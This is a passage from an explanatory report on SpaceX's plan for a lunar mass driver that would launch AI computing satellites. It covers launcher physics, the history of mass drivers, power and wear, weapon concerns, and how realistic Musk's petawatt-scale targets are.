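Braking the empty carrier can add a lot to the launcher's length. In the 1977 design, the carrier weighs more than twice as much as its payload, and the braking section is about 70% as long as the accelerating section. The carriage in Snow and Kolm's later design is much lighter, at about a quarter of the payload's mass, and a self-propelled machine called a "mole" pulls it back.

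### The Navy's catapult

The closest machine in regular use is the electromagnetic catapult on the US Navy's aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. It uses a linear motor, an electric motor unrolled into a straight line. Coils along the deck create a forward-moving magnetic field that pulls a shuttle attached to the aircraft. The aircraft leaves at roughly 70 meters per second, so a lunar launcher would have to be more than 30 times faster.

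Arnold and colleagues describe their mass driver as a linear motor, although writers often treat coil launchers and linear motors as rivals. The main difference is shape. A coil launcher's coils surround the payload like a gun barrel, while the catapult's lie along a flat track. In *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology*, a paper for the American Foreign Policy Council, Sonntag (2026) argues that a flat track would be too long and heavy for the Moon. Arnold and colleagues found that surrounding coils give more acceleration for the same total mass.

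Those arguments are strongest for cargo that can survive very high acceleration. A satellite that tolerates only 30 g (30 times Earth's gravity) needs a track about 10 kilometers long whichever motor drives it, so surrounding coils lose much of their advantage. The coils also limit the payload's width, and Snow and Kolm's are about one meter across. If AI1's 600 square meters of solar panels folded into layers a centimeter thick, they would fill six cubic meters and make a package eight to ten meters long inside coils that wide.

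Another problem is that an AI satellite would be largely metal. Snow and Kolm keep metal as far from their coils as possible because the changing magnetic fields would drive very strong currents through it. A flat track could carry the satellite above the coils, at a safer distance. SpaceX's published illustration shows a raised structure resembling a railroad, which is consistent with a flat track but may not reflect the actual design.

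Linear motors also come in two kinds. In a synchronous motor, the carrier has its own magnets. In an induction motor, the track induces a current in a plain metal plate on the carrier. This design is simple and sturdy, but the current heats the plate. The Navy's catapult uses an induction motor, although Sonntag classes it as synchronous. Heating would be a much bigger problem at lunar launch speeds, so SpaceX couldn't just build a longer version of the catapult.

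### How long the track must be

For steady acceleration, the length of the track depends only on the launch speed v and the acceleration a:

L = v² ÷ 2a

A satellite's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v is its speed. A one-tonne satellite moving at 2.4 kilometers per second has about 2.9 gigajoules, or 800 kilowatt-hours, slightly less than an average American home uses in a month.

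| Acceleration | Track length | Time on the track | Average power for one tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 29 km | 24 seconds | 120 megawatts |
| 30 g | 10 km | 8 seconds | 350 megawatts |
| 100 g | 3 km | 2.4 seconds | 1,200 megawatts |
| 1,000 g | 300 m | 0.24 seconds | 12,000 megawatts |

These figures leave out the carrier, the braking section and electrical losses. Power equals force times speed, so it rises along the track to twice the average, or about 700 megawatts in the 30 g case. A two-tonne satellite like AI1 would need twice the energy and power but the same length of track.

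Launching a two-tonne satellite would take about 1,600 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the 200,000 needed to make it at the rate assumed earlier. SpaceX's difficulty would be delivering the launch energy within a few seconds.

Some published track lengths are too short for the accelerations given with them. Fast Company Middle East, citing the independent researcher Keith Sadlocha, describes a track 1,620 to 5,350 feet (about 500 to 1,600 meters) long that operates at 30 to 400 g. Reaching lunar escape speed would require about 180 g on the longest such track and nearly 600 g on the shortest.

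Near the end of a 10-kilometer track that followed the ground, the guideway would also have to hold the carrier down instead of holding it up. The Moon's surface curves away by several meters over that distance, and above about 1.7 kilometers per second the carrier would be moving faster than a satellite in low lunar orbit, so it would tend to fly off the track. The force needed to hold it down is small, about a sixth of the carrier's weight on Earth.

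### What a folded satellite can withstand

SpaceX has not published an acceleration limit for AI1. Rockets usually subject satellites to a steady 5 to 10 g, so satellites like today's might survive the 29-kilometer track. A shorter track would need a tougher satellite.

The solar panels may be easier to protect than they look. If AI1's panels weighed 600 kilograms and folded into a flat stack of ten square meters, the pressure on the bottom layer at 30 g would be less than a fifth of normal air pressure on Earth. The acceleration would have to press the layers together, because panels standing on edge could buckle. The hinges, latches and motors that unfold the panels are more likely to fail, because the load is concentrated in these small parts.

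The liquid inside the radiators poses a different problem. At 30 g, a two-meter column of coolant as dense as water would press on the bottom of its pipe with about six times normal air pressure, and at 100 g with nearly 20 times. SpaceX could make the pipes thicker, or launch the radiators empty and fill them afterward from a small tank.

Guided artillery shells carry electronics that survive more than 10,000 g, but those circuits are small and can be set in solid resin. An AI computer's chips weigh very little, but it also has large boards, heavy cooling plates and thousands of connections. At 30 g, the mounts for 300 kilograms of electronics would have to support the equivalent of nine tonnes. Vibration could be as damaging as the steady load. If the drive coils were half a meter apart, as in Snow and Kolm's launcher, the carrier would pass 4,800 of them a second by the end of the track.

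The carrier could take much of the strain of launch. In Snow and Kolm's design, an oxygen tank rests in a carriage that bears the launch force, so the tank only has to be strong enough for the flight afterward. A cradle shaped to fit a folded satellite could support it at many points and would stay on the Moon for reuse. Any extra structure in the satellite could be made of lunar aluminum, which would not add to imports.

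A satellite designed for the purpose could therefore plausibly withstand 30 g and perhaps 100, but almost certainly not 1,000. SpaceX could test this cheaply by spinning a folded satellite in a large centrifuge on Earth. The result would greatly narrow the estimate of how much track the company has to build.

### Where the satellites would go

A payload launched below escape speed follows an orbit that returns to its starting point, so without a thruster it hits the Moon within one lap. Snow and Kolm's oxygen tanks therefore each carry a small motor. A tank launched at 1.7 kilometers per second climbs to 100 kilometers, where a push of only about 23 meters per second keeps it in orbit. A thruster may not always be necessary. According to a forum summary by threelonmusketeers, the physicist Pekka Janhunen has proposed using irregularities in the Moon's gravity to put loads into lunar orbit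 without one.

A satellite launched at 2.4 kilometers per second barely escapes the Moon. It would then circle Earth at roughly the Moon's distance and need its thruster to avoid meeting the Moon again. Escaping Earth as well takes hardly any more speed, because the Moon already moves around Earth at about one kilometer per second. A satellite that departs in the direction of that motion needs only about 2.41 kilometers per second to enter its own orbit around the Sun. The launcher is therefore well suited to Musk's deep-space destination. In a social media post that Sonntag quotes, Musk also wrote of accelerating the satellites "to escape velocity with a mass driver".

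Low Earth orbit is closer but much harder to reach. The launcher would have to throw a satellite backward relative to the Moon's motion, at about 2.5 kilometers per second, so that it fell toward Earth. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, it would be moving at about 10.6 kilometers per second, while satellites in orbit there move at 7.6. Slowing it to that speed with a chemical rocket would take propellant weighing more than the satellite itself. Electric thrusters would need far less propellant but would take months.

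Sonntag suggests aerobraking, in which a spacecraft slows by skimming the upper atmosphere, and proposes insulated canisters of lunar steel to protect the cargo. That might work for tanks of oxygen, but every AI satellite would need a heat shield. SpaceX is therefore unlikely to use satellites made on the Moon to replenish its planned fleet of a million in low Earth orbits.

The track's position also matters, because a 10-kilometer track can't be re-aimed once it is built. The Moon always keeps the same face toward Earth, so a fixed track would send satellites on much the same path relative to Earth every time. That suits a steady stream to one region of space, but very different destinations would probably need separate tracks. Project Dyson warns that a fixed direction could also mean waiting for suitable launch times.

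A level track at the south pole would first send satellites north, out of the plane of the Moon's orbit, so they would need slightly more speed to escape Earth's gravity. The terrain is a bigger problem, because the well-lit ridges that would suit a factory are short and steep. SpaceX might have to put the launcher on flatter ground some distance away.

### O'Neill's buckets of rock

Electromagnetic launchers are older than rockets that can reach space. The Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland built one in 1902 that fired 10-kilogram iron projectiles at up to 100 meters per second, according to Snow and Kolm. He gave up because he lacked money and a power source that could deliver energy fast enough. In 1961, two NASA engineers built a small coil gun and proposed a version for launching cargo from a Moon base.

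The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill developed the idea further and named it the mass driver in 1974. He wanted to build enormous space colonies and solar power stations from lunar rock, and planned to throw the rock off the Moon in loads of 1 to 10 kilograms, up to ten times a second. A catcher in space would collect the loads. *The Lunar Gas Gun Mass Driver*, from a NASA study of the period, gives the target as 10 million tonnes over ten years. The study's backup was a gas-powered gun for larger loads.

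*A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a launcher very close to the 30 g case above. It would accelerate 10-kilogram loads of rock at 29 g over 10 kilometers of a 15-kilometer track. About 75 buckets would be on the track at once.

O'Neill and the MIT engineer Henry Kolm then built a first model, Mass Driver 1, with students in 1976 and 1977. It was about two meters long, had about 20 coils, and cost about $2,000. It reached 33 g and about 40 meters per second, but it tested only the acceleration, since the bucket slid on copper rails instead of floating. A lunar launcher would have to reach 60 times the model's speed, which takes 3,600 times as much energy per kilogram.

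Its successor, Mass Driver 2, repeatedly reached several hundred g, according to Smith (2026) in *Mass Drivers. From the ones who actually made the real ones*, an article from the Space Studies Institute, which O'Neill founded. David reports in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* that later prototypes showed a launcher only 160 meters long could throw material off the Moon. A launcher that short would subject its load to about 1,800 g, which rock can withstand. The prototypes were all laboratory machines, and nobody has yet used an electromagnetic track to bring anything near a tonne to lunar escape speed.

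O'Neill's mass driver results support Musk's plan less than the shared name suggests. Smith objects to calling SpaceX's launcher a mass driver because O'Neill used the term for a looped machine that throws a stream of small, identical loads of raw material. Losing a load of rock costs almost nothing, while each AI1-sized satellite would carry about $3 million of computing equipment at Forethought's prices. Rock also needs no protection from high acceleration, so its launcher can be short.

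SpaceX could get some of O'Neill's advantages by launching parts instead of finished satellites. Handmer (2026), in *How to build a lunar mass driver*, distinguishes between throwing raw rock for processing in space, partly refined material and finished products. If the launcher sent up only frames, glass and radiator panels, the chips could fly from Earth to meet them in space without landing on the Moon. That would remove the most expensive part of the imports problem. But SpaceX would then need machines in space to catch and assemble the parts, and Musk has described launching complete satellites.

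### Newer designs, in the United States and China

Most recent proposals are also for bulk cargo. Snow and Kolm designed a launcher, which they call a quenchgun, to send a one-tonne tank of liquid oxygen into lunar orbit every two hours, or nearly 4,400 tonnes a year. Its coils are superconductors, which carry current without resistance, so the barrel can store the launch energy while a modest power plant charges it. As the carriage reaches each coil, it takes over that coil's energy. The coil then "quenches", or stops superconducting, so it can't pull the carriage back. Snow's team tested the principle in 1985 on a small model with ordinary conductors.

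Sonntag gives the one-tonne version a 147-meter barrel and a total mass of about 372 tonnes, which would take four Starship landings to deliver. The barrel is much shorter than a 10-kilometer track, but the load would have to survive 1,150 g. Sonntag also describes the design as sending cargo to low Earth orbit, although Snow and Kolm designed it to reach only lunar orbit. Launching the same load toward Earth would take more than twice the energy, and the cargo would still have to brake on arrival.

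General Atomics, which makes the Navy's catapult, has proposed developing it into a lunar launcher. David's *Could we launch resources from the moon with electromagnetic railguns?* describes a 100-kilogram launch package and a speed of 1.68 kilometers per second, enough to reach a low lunar orbit. Robert Peterkin of General Atomics said the company would need to show at least 100 launches without replacing any parts.

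Students at the University of Washington have worked on a smaller scale with Lockheed Martin's support. In *Lunar Electromotive Launch*, Bedru, Danh and colleagues (2024) tested a bench-sized coil gun, using a high-speed camera to compare the projectile's exit speed with their computer model. In *Lunar Electromotive Launcher*, a second team, Ala, Anderson and colleagues (2025), studied a version for sending ice from the lunar south pole into space.

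Sonntag describes a 2024 Chinese proposal for a rotating launcher, from the Shanghai Institute of Satellite Engineering and another aerospace organization. An arm on magnetic bearings would spin up a load and release it toward Earth. The launcher would be less than 100 meters across and use about 1.3 megawatt-hours per launch, recovering up to 70% of that as it slowed down. The researchers expect it to cut transport costs to about a tenth of a rocket's. Sonntag reports no tests of it. At lunar escape speed, a load on a 50-meter arm would experience nearly 12,000 g, so the machine could return lunar minerals but not launch anything like AI1.

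Private companies are working on related machines, mostly for use on Earth. Auriga Space raised $5 million in 2023 for a track to replace a rocket's first stage, and Electromagnetic Launch Inc. has patented a quenchgun design. SpinLaunch, which uses a rotating arm, last reported a test flight in September 2022 and has since turned to building satellites. Sonntag told David, in *Companies like SpaceX want electromagnetic catapults on the moon*, that no design is ready to scale up but that a commercially useful launcher could exist by the mid-2030s with enough funding. That date seems possible for a launcher that carries small loads of oxygen or metal, but much less likely for a 10-kilometer track that launches two-tonne satellites.

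### What SpaceX has disclosed

SpaceX has said very little about its own launcher. The company defines "mass driver" in the glossary of its prospectus and says it intends to build one on the Moon. Beyond that, the public has seen only an illustration and an animation.

SpaceX has not given the track's length, acceleration, payload size or motor type. It has not named a site, described a power supply or announced a test of even a small model. The track's length depends on how much acceleration the satellites can withstand, and SpaceX can't finish designing a Moon-built satellite until it knows how hard the launcher will accelerate it. A test program on Earth would be the first convincing sign that SpaceX had started working on the problem.

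### Aim, wear, power and dust

A small error in launch speed grows as the satellite climbs away from the Moon. If the satellite is launched just fast enough to escape Earth's gravity, an error of one meter per second at launch becomes about six meters per second once it is clear of the Moon, and after a day it would be some 500 kilometers off course. This was a severe problem for O'Neill's unpowered rocks, which had to hit a catcher. AI satellites would have thrusters and could probably correct such an error within hours of unfolding their panels.

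The track would still have to be very straight, because a bump barely felt on a train would cause a violent jolt at 2.4 kilometers per second. The MIT study called for alignment within one millimeter over the first 10 kilometers. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* also warns that the ground temperature changes by 280 °C between lunar day and night. An unbroken aluminum track of that length would expand and contract by more than 60 meters. Builders could divide the track into short sections with gaps, shade it and adjust its supports automatically. Arnold and colleagues add that optical sensors could measure the carrier's position and steering coils could correct its path as it moved. Particle accelerators already make similar corrections to much faster beams.

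A railgun wears quickly because it passes current through a moving contact between two rails, which damages them. The Navy's test rails lasted for hundreds of shots, according to Sonntag. Coil launchers avoid this contact, but their coils and supports would still flex with every launch and could crack from fatigue. At SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, sending up one gigawatt a year would take 5,000 launches of two-tonne satellites, or about 14 a day. At that rate, a launcher that met Peterkin's goal of 100 launches without replacing parts could run for about a week before needing new ones.

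The power supply may be harder to build than the track. Fourteen launches a day would need only about one megawatt on average before losses, but each two-tonne shot at 30 g would draw an average of 700 megawatts and twice that at the end. The launcher must therefore store energy between shots. Capacitors release energy fastest, but in typical large installations they hold only one or two kilojoules per kilogram. Storing the 5.8 gigajoules for one shot would take roughly 3,000 to 6,000 tonnes of them, which would need 30 to 60 Starship landings to deliver. For this reason, Snow and Kolm rejected capacitors for heavy payloads. Handmer also considers pulsed power a harder engineering problem than the rail, according to Auto Research Reports' *Source Review*.

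Flywheels or superconducting coils could store the same energy in much less mass. The quenchgun's coils store it within the barrel, but they need refrigeration, and an uncontrolled quench could release enough energy to destroy part of the launcher. A longer track with gentler acceleration would reduce the peak power but not the energy stored. SpaceX might eventually make some of the equipment from lunar metal, but the first launcher would probably need heavy imported equipment, which counts as part of the factory's mass in the earlier calculation.

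Dust would be as much of a problem for the launcher as for the factory, and some lunar grains contain iron, which the launcher's magnets would attract. Project Dyson suggests sealing the motors, though this would add weight. SpaceX could also cover the track. Unlike a rocket, the launcher has no exhaust, so it would raise little dust.

### Could it be a weapon?

A launcher that can send a tonne of cargo toward Earth can also be used as a weapon to fire a tonne of metal at it. Sonntag calls a lunar mass driver a potential "unassailable, undetectable first-strike platform". Current warning systems look mainly for the hot exhaust of missiles rising from Earth, and a mass driver produces none. An attack on the launcher from Earth would take days to arrive. Sonntag calculates that half a tonne of lunar steel hitting the ground at 3.7 kilometers per second would deliver 3.4 gigajoules, compared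 with about 2 for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

That would be a serious weapon, but far less powerful than a nuclear warhead. Even if the atmosphere didn't slow the steel from its entry speed of 11 kilometers per second, the impact would release the energy of about seven tonnes of TNT, compared with around 300,000 tonnes for an American W87 nuclear warhead. To use nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to bring them to the Moon in secret. The Outer Space Treaty forbids putting them there, and intelligence agencies would be looking for them.

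The projectile would also take days to reach Earth, compared with about half an hour for a long-range missile. *lunar bombardment of earth is practical*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts this delay and suggests storing projectiles in long orbits, where each could strike about once a week. Sonntag replies that a long flight gives no warning if ordinary cargo follows the same route. This argument is good for a launcher that regularly sends oxygen to low Earth orbit, but weaker for one that launches AI satellites. Those would be heading away from Earth, so anything falling toward it would stand out. But somebody would have to be watching, and a satellite with thrusters could turn back later.

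SpaceX's launcher would also be harder to defend than Sonntag's. Builders could bury Sonntag's 147-meter barrel under regolith, but SpaceX's 10-kilometer track would be exposed, and a break anywhere along it would stop the launches.

Sonntag recommends radars between Earth and the Moon, inspections at the launcher, advance notice of launches and agreed limits on payloads and flight paths. The Outer Space Treaty bans military bases on the Moon but has no rules for a civilian machine that its owner could turn into a weapon. Sonntag expects countries that did not help build a mass driver to see it as hostile even if its purpose were innocent. SpaceX is also a major US military contractor, which would make it harder to persuade China or Russia that the launcher was only for data centers.

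## What 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year would require

A launcher sending up 14 two-tonne satellites a day would add about one gigawatt of computing a year. In the February memo, Musk set a goal for the Moon of 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, half a million to a million times as much. On 11 November 2026 he wrote on X that SpaceX was aiming for one terawatt a year from Earth, "rising to over 1PW/year from the Moon", according to Punto Informatico's *SpaceX, il piano di Musk per alimentare l'AI con l'energia del Sole*. A petawatt (PW) is 1,000 terawatts.

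The requirements can be roughly estimated by assuming SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, two-tonne satellites, a launch speed of 2.4 kilometers per second and no losses. The first and last assumptions favor the plan.

### Billions of tonnes of satellites

At 100 kilowatts per tonne, 500 terawatts of satellites a year would weigh 5 billion tonnes, and 1,000 terawatts would weigh 10 billion. The lunar factories would have to finish 160 to 320 tonnes every second, or 80 to 160 satellites. The world's steelmakers produce about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. The lunar factories would have to build roughly three to five times that weight in working spacecraft.

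The Moon has more than enough material for the satellites. Their aluminum would require 15 to 30 billion tonnes of highland soil a year, well above the roughly 9 billion tonnes of coal the world mines annually, but the Moon weighs about 70 billion billion tonnes. The launchers would be a bigger problem. No one has yet built a 10-kilometer track that can launch a satellite every second, with about eight accelerating along it at any moment, and SpaceX would need 80 to 160 of them.

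Launching alone would draw an average of 0.5 to 0.9 terawatts, or 13 to 25% of the world's current average electricity generation of about 3.6 terawatts. Making the satellites would take 57 to 114 terawatts, assuming 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the rough figure used earlier for a lunar factory. That is three to six times the energy people now use in every form, including oil, gas and coal.

The factories could in principle supply that power with solar panels they made themselves. If the panels followed the Sun, turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity and spent half their time in the dark, they would cover 420,000 to 840,000 square kilometers. That is one to two times the area of California, but only 1 to 2% of the Moon's surface. SpaceX would have to hold back a little under a quarter of one year's panels to power the factories, plus whatever it needed to store energy through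 the two-week nights. Musk said in November that SpaceX had ordered machines from the German company Singulus that could make 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. A lunar industry would need 5,000 to 10,000 times that capacity.

Most of these figures depend directly on specific power:

| Specific power | Satellites per year | Tonnes per second | Launch power | Factory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
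| 70 kW per tonne (AI1) | 7 to 14 billion tonnes | 230 to 450 | 0.7 to 1.3 TW | 81 to 163 TW |
| 100 kW per tonne (SpaceX's target) | 5 to 10 billion tonnes | 160 to 320 | 0.5 to 0.9 TW | 57 to 114 TW |
| 1,000 kW per tonne (hypothetical) | 0.5 to 1 billion tonnes | 16 to 32 | 0.05 to 0.09 TW | 6 to 11 TW |

A tenfold improvement would bring the tonnage below that of the steel industry, but it would be very hard to achieve because the whole satellite could weigh only one kilogram per kilowatt of computing. SpaceX hopes its panels will eventually produce more than 250 watts per square meter, according to a machine transcript of its June video, Sozai's *JUST RECORDED*. Each kilowatt would then need four square meters of panel. Even if the panels were as light as office paper, they would take up a third of the kilogram, leaving the rest for the chips, radiators, frame and lasers. Satellites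 made on the Moon would probably be heavier, with thicker metal and less efficient solar cells.

### A thousand Terafabs

Lighter satellites would not reduce the number of chips needed. Terafab's long-term goal is to make one terawatt of chips a year, so SpaceX would need 500 to 1,000 times that output.

In the June video, Musk said he expected Terafab to cover about 100 million square feet, ten times the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. A thousand Terafabs would have a combined floor area of 9,300 square kilometers, about the size of Cyprus. He equated a terawatt with a billion chips of one kilowatt each, where a chip is the largest piece of silicon that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. At that rate, 1,000 terawatts would take a trillion chips a year, or about 120 for every person on Earth. The number of finished processors would be lower, because today's biggest processors join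 two or more such chips.

If the chips came from Earth, Starship would have to carry them to the Moon. Their weight would depend heavily on how much other hardware came with them. A bare silicon chip of the largest size, drawing one kilowatt, is about 8.6 square centimeters, less than a millimeter thick, and weighs about 1.5 grams. Nvidia's H100 PCIe card, which includes a board, memory and a heat sink, weighs about 1.2 kilograms and draws 350 watts. A complete GB300 rack weighs about ten kilograms per kilowatt, the same as SpaceX's target for an entire satellite.

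| What comes from Earth | Mass per kilowatt | Mass per year for 1,000 TW | Starship landings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare processor silicon | 1.5 g | 1.5 million tonnes | 15,000 |
| Chips on stripped-down boards, with power converters | 1 kg | 1 billion tonnes | 10 million |
| Cards like the H100 PCIe | 3.4 kg | 3.4 billion tonnes | 34 million |
| Complete racks | 10 kg | 10 billion tonnes | 100 million |

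For comparison, Musk said on SpaceX's August earnings call that he hoped Starship would lift "well over 1 million tons to orbit per year" and probably 10 million in the end, up from about 2,500 now (SpaceX, 2026). Landing a tonne on the Moon takes 7 to 23 tonnes of launch capacity, because the tankers must be launched too. If SpaceX devoted all 10 million tonnes to the Moon, it could land 0.4 to 1.4 million tonnes a year.

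With one kilogram of electronics per kilowatt, that cargo would supply 0.4 to 1.4 terawatts of satellites. SpaceX could launch about a terawatt of finished satellites from Earth with the same rockets, so it would not need the Moon for that output. To reach the memo's range, it would have to cut imports from Earth to less than three grams per kilowatt, or 0.03% of the satellite's mass. That is enough for bare processors and perhaps their memory, but the lunar factory would have to make every circuit board, connector, power converter, laser and sensor. Refueling landers with lunar oxygen might raise the limit to seven grams, which would not change the result much.

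Musk said in the June video that SpaceX could "conceivably" make the chips on the Moon too. At the scale in the memo, it would almost have to. But the lunar factory looked manageable because the chips were assumed to be imported, so evidence that such a factory is feasible does little to show that SpaceX could reach a petawatt a year.

### A percentage of the Sun

Musk wrote in the memo that the lunar satellites would "harness a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A year's production of satellites, totaling 1,000 terawatts (10¹⁵ watts), would use less than three trillionths of that. Adding 1,000 terawatts a year, the factory would take 3.8 billion years to reach one percent, even if no satellite wore out. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 5,000 terawatts, far below one percent.

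Musk's other claim, that humanity would "meaningfully ascend the Kardashev scale", holds up better. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964 as a way of classifying civilizations that astronomers might detect. In the version Musk uses, a Type I civilization commands the energy available on its planet, Type II that of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

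K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, which gives a K of 0.73. A fleet of 5,000 terawatts would raise it to 0.97, just short of Type I. Because the scale is logarithmic, Type II requires about ten billion times as much power as Type I.

By June Musk had chosen a smaller target. He said in the video that a civilization using 1% of the Sun's energy would be "extremely kick-ass", and that SpaceX was aiming for a millionth. He was right that even this would be an enormous achievement, since it is about 19 million times the energy people use now. In the memo, as SatNow reproduces it, he said a millionth would take "over a million times" today's energy use, which is true but a large understatement. SpaceX would need 380,000 years to reach a millionth at 1,000 terawatts a year.

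Growth would shorten these times dramatically. The next table starts at 1,000 terawatts a year and again assumes that satellites last forever.

| Yearly growth in output | Time to a millionth of the Sun's power | Time to one percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380,000 years | 3.8 billion years |
| 3% | 320 years | 630 years |
| 10% | 110 years | 210 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 19 years | 32 years |

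This is presumably what Musk means by "self-growing" bases. Factories that built more factories could double their output quickly, as NASA's engineers imagined in 1980, but they would need energy and raw material at every step. Solar panels covering the entire Moon would supply about 2,600 terawatts, enough to make roughly 23,000 terawatts of satellites a year. Output that doubled every year would pass that level within five years. SpaceX would then have to either beam power down from space and find a way to cool the Moon, or build its factories elsewhere. Material would run short later. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, satellites using one percent of the Sun's power would weigh more than half as much as the Moon.

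A millionth would need only about one part in 20,000 of the Moon's mass, so it doesn't run into the same problem and is physically possible. But any such forecast depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which nobody has measured.

SpaceX would also have to reach 1,000 terawatts a year. In the June video, Musk hoped to be launching AI satellites from Earth at a rate of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 and then to increase that rate tenfold every year. He asked viewers to take this with a grain of salt. Growing from one gigawatt to 1,000 terawatts takes six tenfold increases, or 20 doublings. World solar installations, one of the fastest-growing industries in history, have doubled about every three years since 2010. At that pace, 20 doublings would take 60 years.

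### Who would use it?

SpaceX is already expanding its computing on the ground very quickly. It had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026. In October, Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and said he would be surprised to have less than 13 by the end of 2027, according to a Chinese account of the earnings call, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That would be about as much data center capacity as Google built between 1999 and 2026, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), which identifies sites for more than 9 gigawatts of it. The lower end of the lunar target, 500 terawatts added every year, is still more than 38,000 times 13 gigawatts.

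No published forecast of demand comes anywhere near this. Musk himself thought in June that the whole chip industry was heading for about 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year. The Deloitte estimate that The Space Review cites, 123 gigawatts for American AI data centers in 2035, is about a four-thousandth of 500 terawatts. (Musk also said in November that 100 gigawatts in space equals 800 on Earth, but he was comparing solar power, which on the ground needs batteries and winter backup. A watt that reaches a chip does the same work in either place.)

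Forecasts of this kind have often been too low for AI, so a much larger market is still possible. On the August call, Musk said that demand was growing by at least 200% a year, while the output of memory chips, the current bottleneck, was growing by about 20%. Raising the industry's 100 gigawatts a year to 1,000 terawatts would be a 10,000-fold increase, which would take a little over eight years at 200% annual growth and about 50 years at 20%. Musk's figures therefore suggest that supply would limit growth for decades.

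The use for so much computing is still unclear. A thousand terawatts a year would be about 120 kilowatts per person, equivalent to a new AI1 satellite for everyone on Earth every year. Musk also suggested on the call that an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, might one day do work comparable to a human engineer's. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about a kilowatt, so if Musk is right, 1,000 terawatts would power the equivalent of a trillion engineers. They could design things much faster than people could build or test them, so factories, laboratories and raw materials would probably limit their value well before computing did.

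If the demand did exist, Musk would be right that it could not be met on Earth. Generating a thousand terawatts from reactors or fuel would add about two watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Five years of production at that rate would add five times as much heat.

### Work that can wait

Signal delay limits what satellites in deep space could do. Musk said in the June video that light takes only about three milliseconds to reach a satellite 600 to 800 kilometers up. At the Moon's distance, a signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way. A satellite orbiting the Sun on its own could be 150 million kilometers away or more, and a signal would then take at least eight minutes each way.

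Conversation, driving and the control of robots would have to stay on Earth or in low orbits. Deep space would be much better suited to jobs that run for hours without help, such as searching for mathematical proofs, simulating materials, screening drugs or producing text to train other models. AI agents fall in between. An agent that looked up 1,000 web pages one after another would spend about 43 minutes waiting for signals if it were as far away as the Moon, and more than 11 days at 150 million kilometers. Storing a copy of the web on the satellites would avoid most of that delay, but not if the agent had to deal with people or run experiments.

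Sending results to Earth would also be harder. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a signal from the Moon's distance arrives about 150,000 times weaker than one from 1,000 kilometers away. This would hardly matter for text, because the files are so small, but video and large scientific datasets would need bigger telescopes or long chains of relay satellites.

Training a large model depends more on fast links between chips than on a fast link to Earth. Each of the 72 processors in a GB300 rack can exchange about 800 gigabits per second with other racks, or about 58 terabits per second for the whole rack. Musk expects each AI satellite to have about one terabit per second of laser links. SpaceX could add lasers or fly the satellites closer together, as Google plans to do in Project Suncatcher, with gaps of a few hundred meters. Researchers are also working on training methods that need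 less communication. Slower links between satellites may not matter much commercially. Musk told analysts in August that training the company's own model, Grok, might use only about 10% of its computing, with far more going to running finished models and to customers.

### From a petawatt to a million Earths

Musk's production target has changed little since February, though one petawatt a year, the top of the memo's range, had become the minimum by November. His economic claims have grown much faster. On the August call he said lunar factories could "probably scale to 1,000x the economy of Earth", measured by the intelligence they launched, and perhaps a million times. On 8 October he wrote that the company's value could one day exceed today's world economy by "orders of magnitude". *This Will Sound Super Crazy* (Tiarsmith, 2026) pointed out that this was a larger claim than one he had made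 in July. In late November he put the company's possible value at about a million times the world's annual output, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Be Worth 1 Million Times Annual Global Economic*.

Musk did not explain the figure of 1,000 in August, and "intelligence" cannot be directly compared with the size of an economy. The figure may come from the June video, in which he described the Moon as the way to get 1,000 times beyond a terawatt a year. On the August call, he also guessed that a watt of Nvidia's newest chips would bring in $30 to $50, presumably per year. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 terawatts would earn $150 to $250 quadrillion a year, more than 1,000 times the world economy of roughly $120 trillion.

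The claim is consistent with the petawatt target if prices stay the same, but they would fall, because today's prices reflect a shortage and SpaceX would be increasing the supply tens of thousands of times. Customers on Earth also cannot spend 1,000 times what they earn. The money would have to come from a new economy in space, run largely by AI, and Musk has not described one.

Musk tied the figure of a million to sustaining life on several planets and to using a millionth of the Sun's energy, which is more than a million times what people use today. He seems to assume that economic value rises in step with energy use. But over the past half century, rich countries have produced steadily more value from each unit of energy, so the two are loosely linked at best. EconoTimes also noted that he was comparing a company's total value with what the world produces in one year.

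## What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX included the lunar plan in its prospectus, but described it more cautiously than Musk does and warned buyers that it might never make commercial sense. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over false or misleading statements in the prospectus, so Musk has much less freedom there than on X, where he has speculated that SpaceX could be worth a million times the world's annual output.

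### From a confidential draft to the stock market

In April 2026, SpaceX sent a confidential draft of its registration papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Filing confidentially lets a company answer the SEC's questions before competitors see its finances, but it must publish the papers at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. On 21 April, before SpaceX had published its papers, Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quoted the draft's warnings about data centers in space and industry on the Moon. SpaceX was then hoping to raise about $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion.

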